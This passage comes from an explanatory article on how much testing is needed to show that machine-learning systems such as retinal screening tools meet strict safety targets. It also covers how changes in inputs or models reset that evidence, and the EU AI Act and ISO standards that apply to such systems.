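The last row reflects a real requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby give less than one failure in a billion demands as a typical requirement for critical computer-controlled systems, and conclude that testing alone cannot show that a system meets it.

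Claims about missed disease need even more patients, because only those who have the disease count towards the sample. In India, 3.7% of the patients with gradable pictures had severe disease. Finding 299 severe cases would require labelling pictures from about 8,100 patients, and finding 2,995 would require about 81,000.

Brant and colleagues report a miss rate of 0% for severe disease, but their 146 cases are only enough to rule out a rate above 2.0%. They estimate that the system has referred at least 22,200 patients with severe disease. If the system had missed 2% of that many severe cases, about 450 people would have received no referral. The study also kept only images on which all three graders agreed, which may have removed some of the hardest ones.

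The cases must be independent as well. If errors cluster by hospital, n cases are worth only about

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where m is the number of cases per hospital and ρ is the correlation between errors within a hospital. With 3,000 cases from 30 hospitals and a correlation of just 0.01, the result is about 1,500, half of what a claim of 1 in 1,000 needs.

### Why a change resets the count

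Suppose a system has passed 3,000 independent cases without an error, and a clinic then buys a new camera. None of the 3,000 pictures came from that camera, so there are no test cases for the new conditions. Engineers may have good reasons to expect the new camera's pictures to resemble the old ones, but those reasons then become part of the safety case and need their own evidence.

Even a small change can undo a strict claim. If 1% of inputs are now of a new kind on which the network might always be wrong, the error rate could be as high as

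0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.1%,

eleven times the original bound. An input gate that stopped 95% of the new kind would reduce this to about 0.15%, still above the original 0.1%. And the 95% would need its own evidence, which the developer cannot get without examples of the new inputs.

Changing the model also resets the count, since an update meant to improve performance can make it worse. If an error appears after 2,000 test cases and the developer retrains the network to correct it, the count starts again, because the earlier successes came from the old network.

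Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting the network less and surrounding it with simpler components that guard against its errors. This doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the network is wrong in 10% of cases. To bring the overall error rate down to 1 in 1,000, a guard must catch 99% of those errors. Showing this by testing requires the guard to catch 299 network errors without missing any. Collecting that many errors takes about 3,000 cases, as many as testing the combined system directly.

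The savings come from guards that engineers can analyse rather than only test, such as a calculation that keeps a vehicle within its braking distance. But the calculation requires the positions of other vehicles, which Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge are hard to get without another AI component. The safety case must then also cover that component's errors, including those that fog causes in both components at once.

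### What law and standards require

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those in their environment. A fail-safe plan is one permitted way to achieve this. The systems must also resist attacks such as altered inputs and poisoned training data.

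Article 15 requires manufacturers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but it sets no numerical limit and does not mention calibration, uncertainty estimates or refusal rates. The article itself would not stop a manufacturer from declaring 97% sensitivity on accepted images without adding that the gate had refused a fifth of all images. Finck (2025) finds legal shortcomings in these provisions and aims to inform the standards and guidelines that will have to address them.

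These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the necessary standards and national authorities were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Products already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a privately run clinic started screening a new population with an exempt product, the old error count would no longer be valid, but the product would remain exempt because its design had not changed. Medical-device law would still require the manufacturer to monitor the product's performance.

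Cars and aircraft follow their own sectoral laws, which are later to adopt requirements corresponding to the Act's. For road vehicles, the standard ISO 21448 already addresses a central open-world problem. According to the National Academies, it covers risks that arise when nothing has broken but the system meets a situation beyond its capabilities, or people misuse it in a foreseeable way. One example is a fully working camera that captures an unknown sign. ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles and guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, deal specifically with machine learning.

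ISO/IEC is still preparing an international specification, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, which is to define terms and set requirements for developing and using these methods. The outline published by BSI, the British standards body, also includes an overview of approaches and worked use cases. DIN, the German standards body, lists a joint group on functional safety and AI as responsible for the project. The project entered the committee's work programme in August 2024, and in May 2026 the Serbian standards institute still listed it at that early stage.
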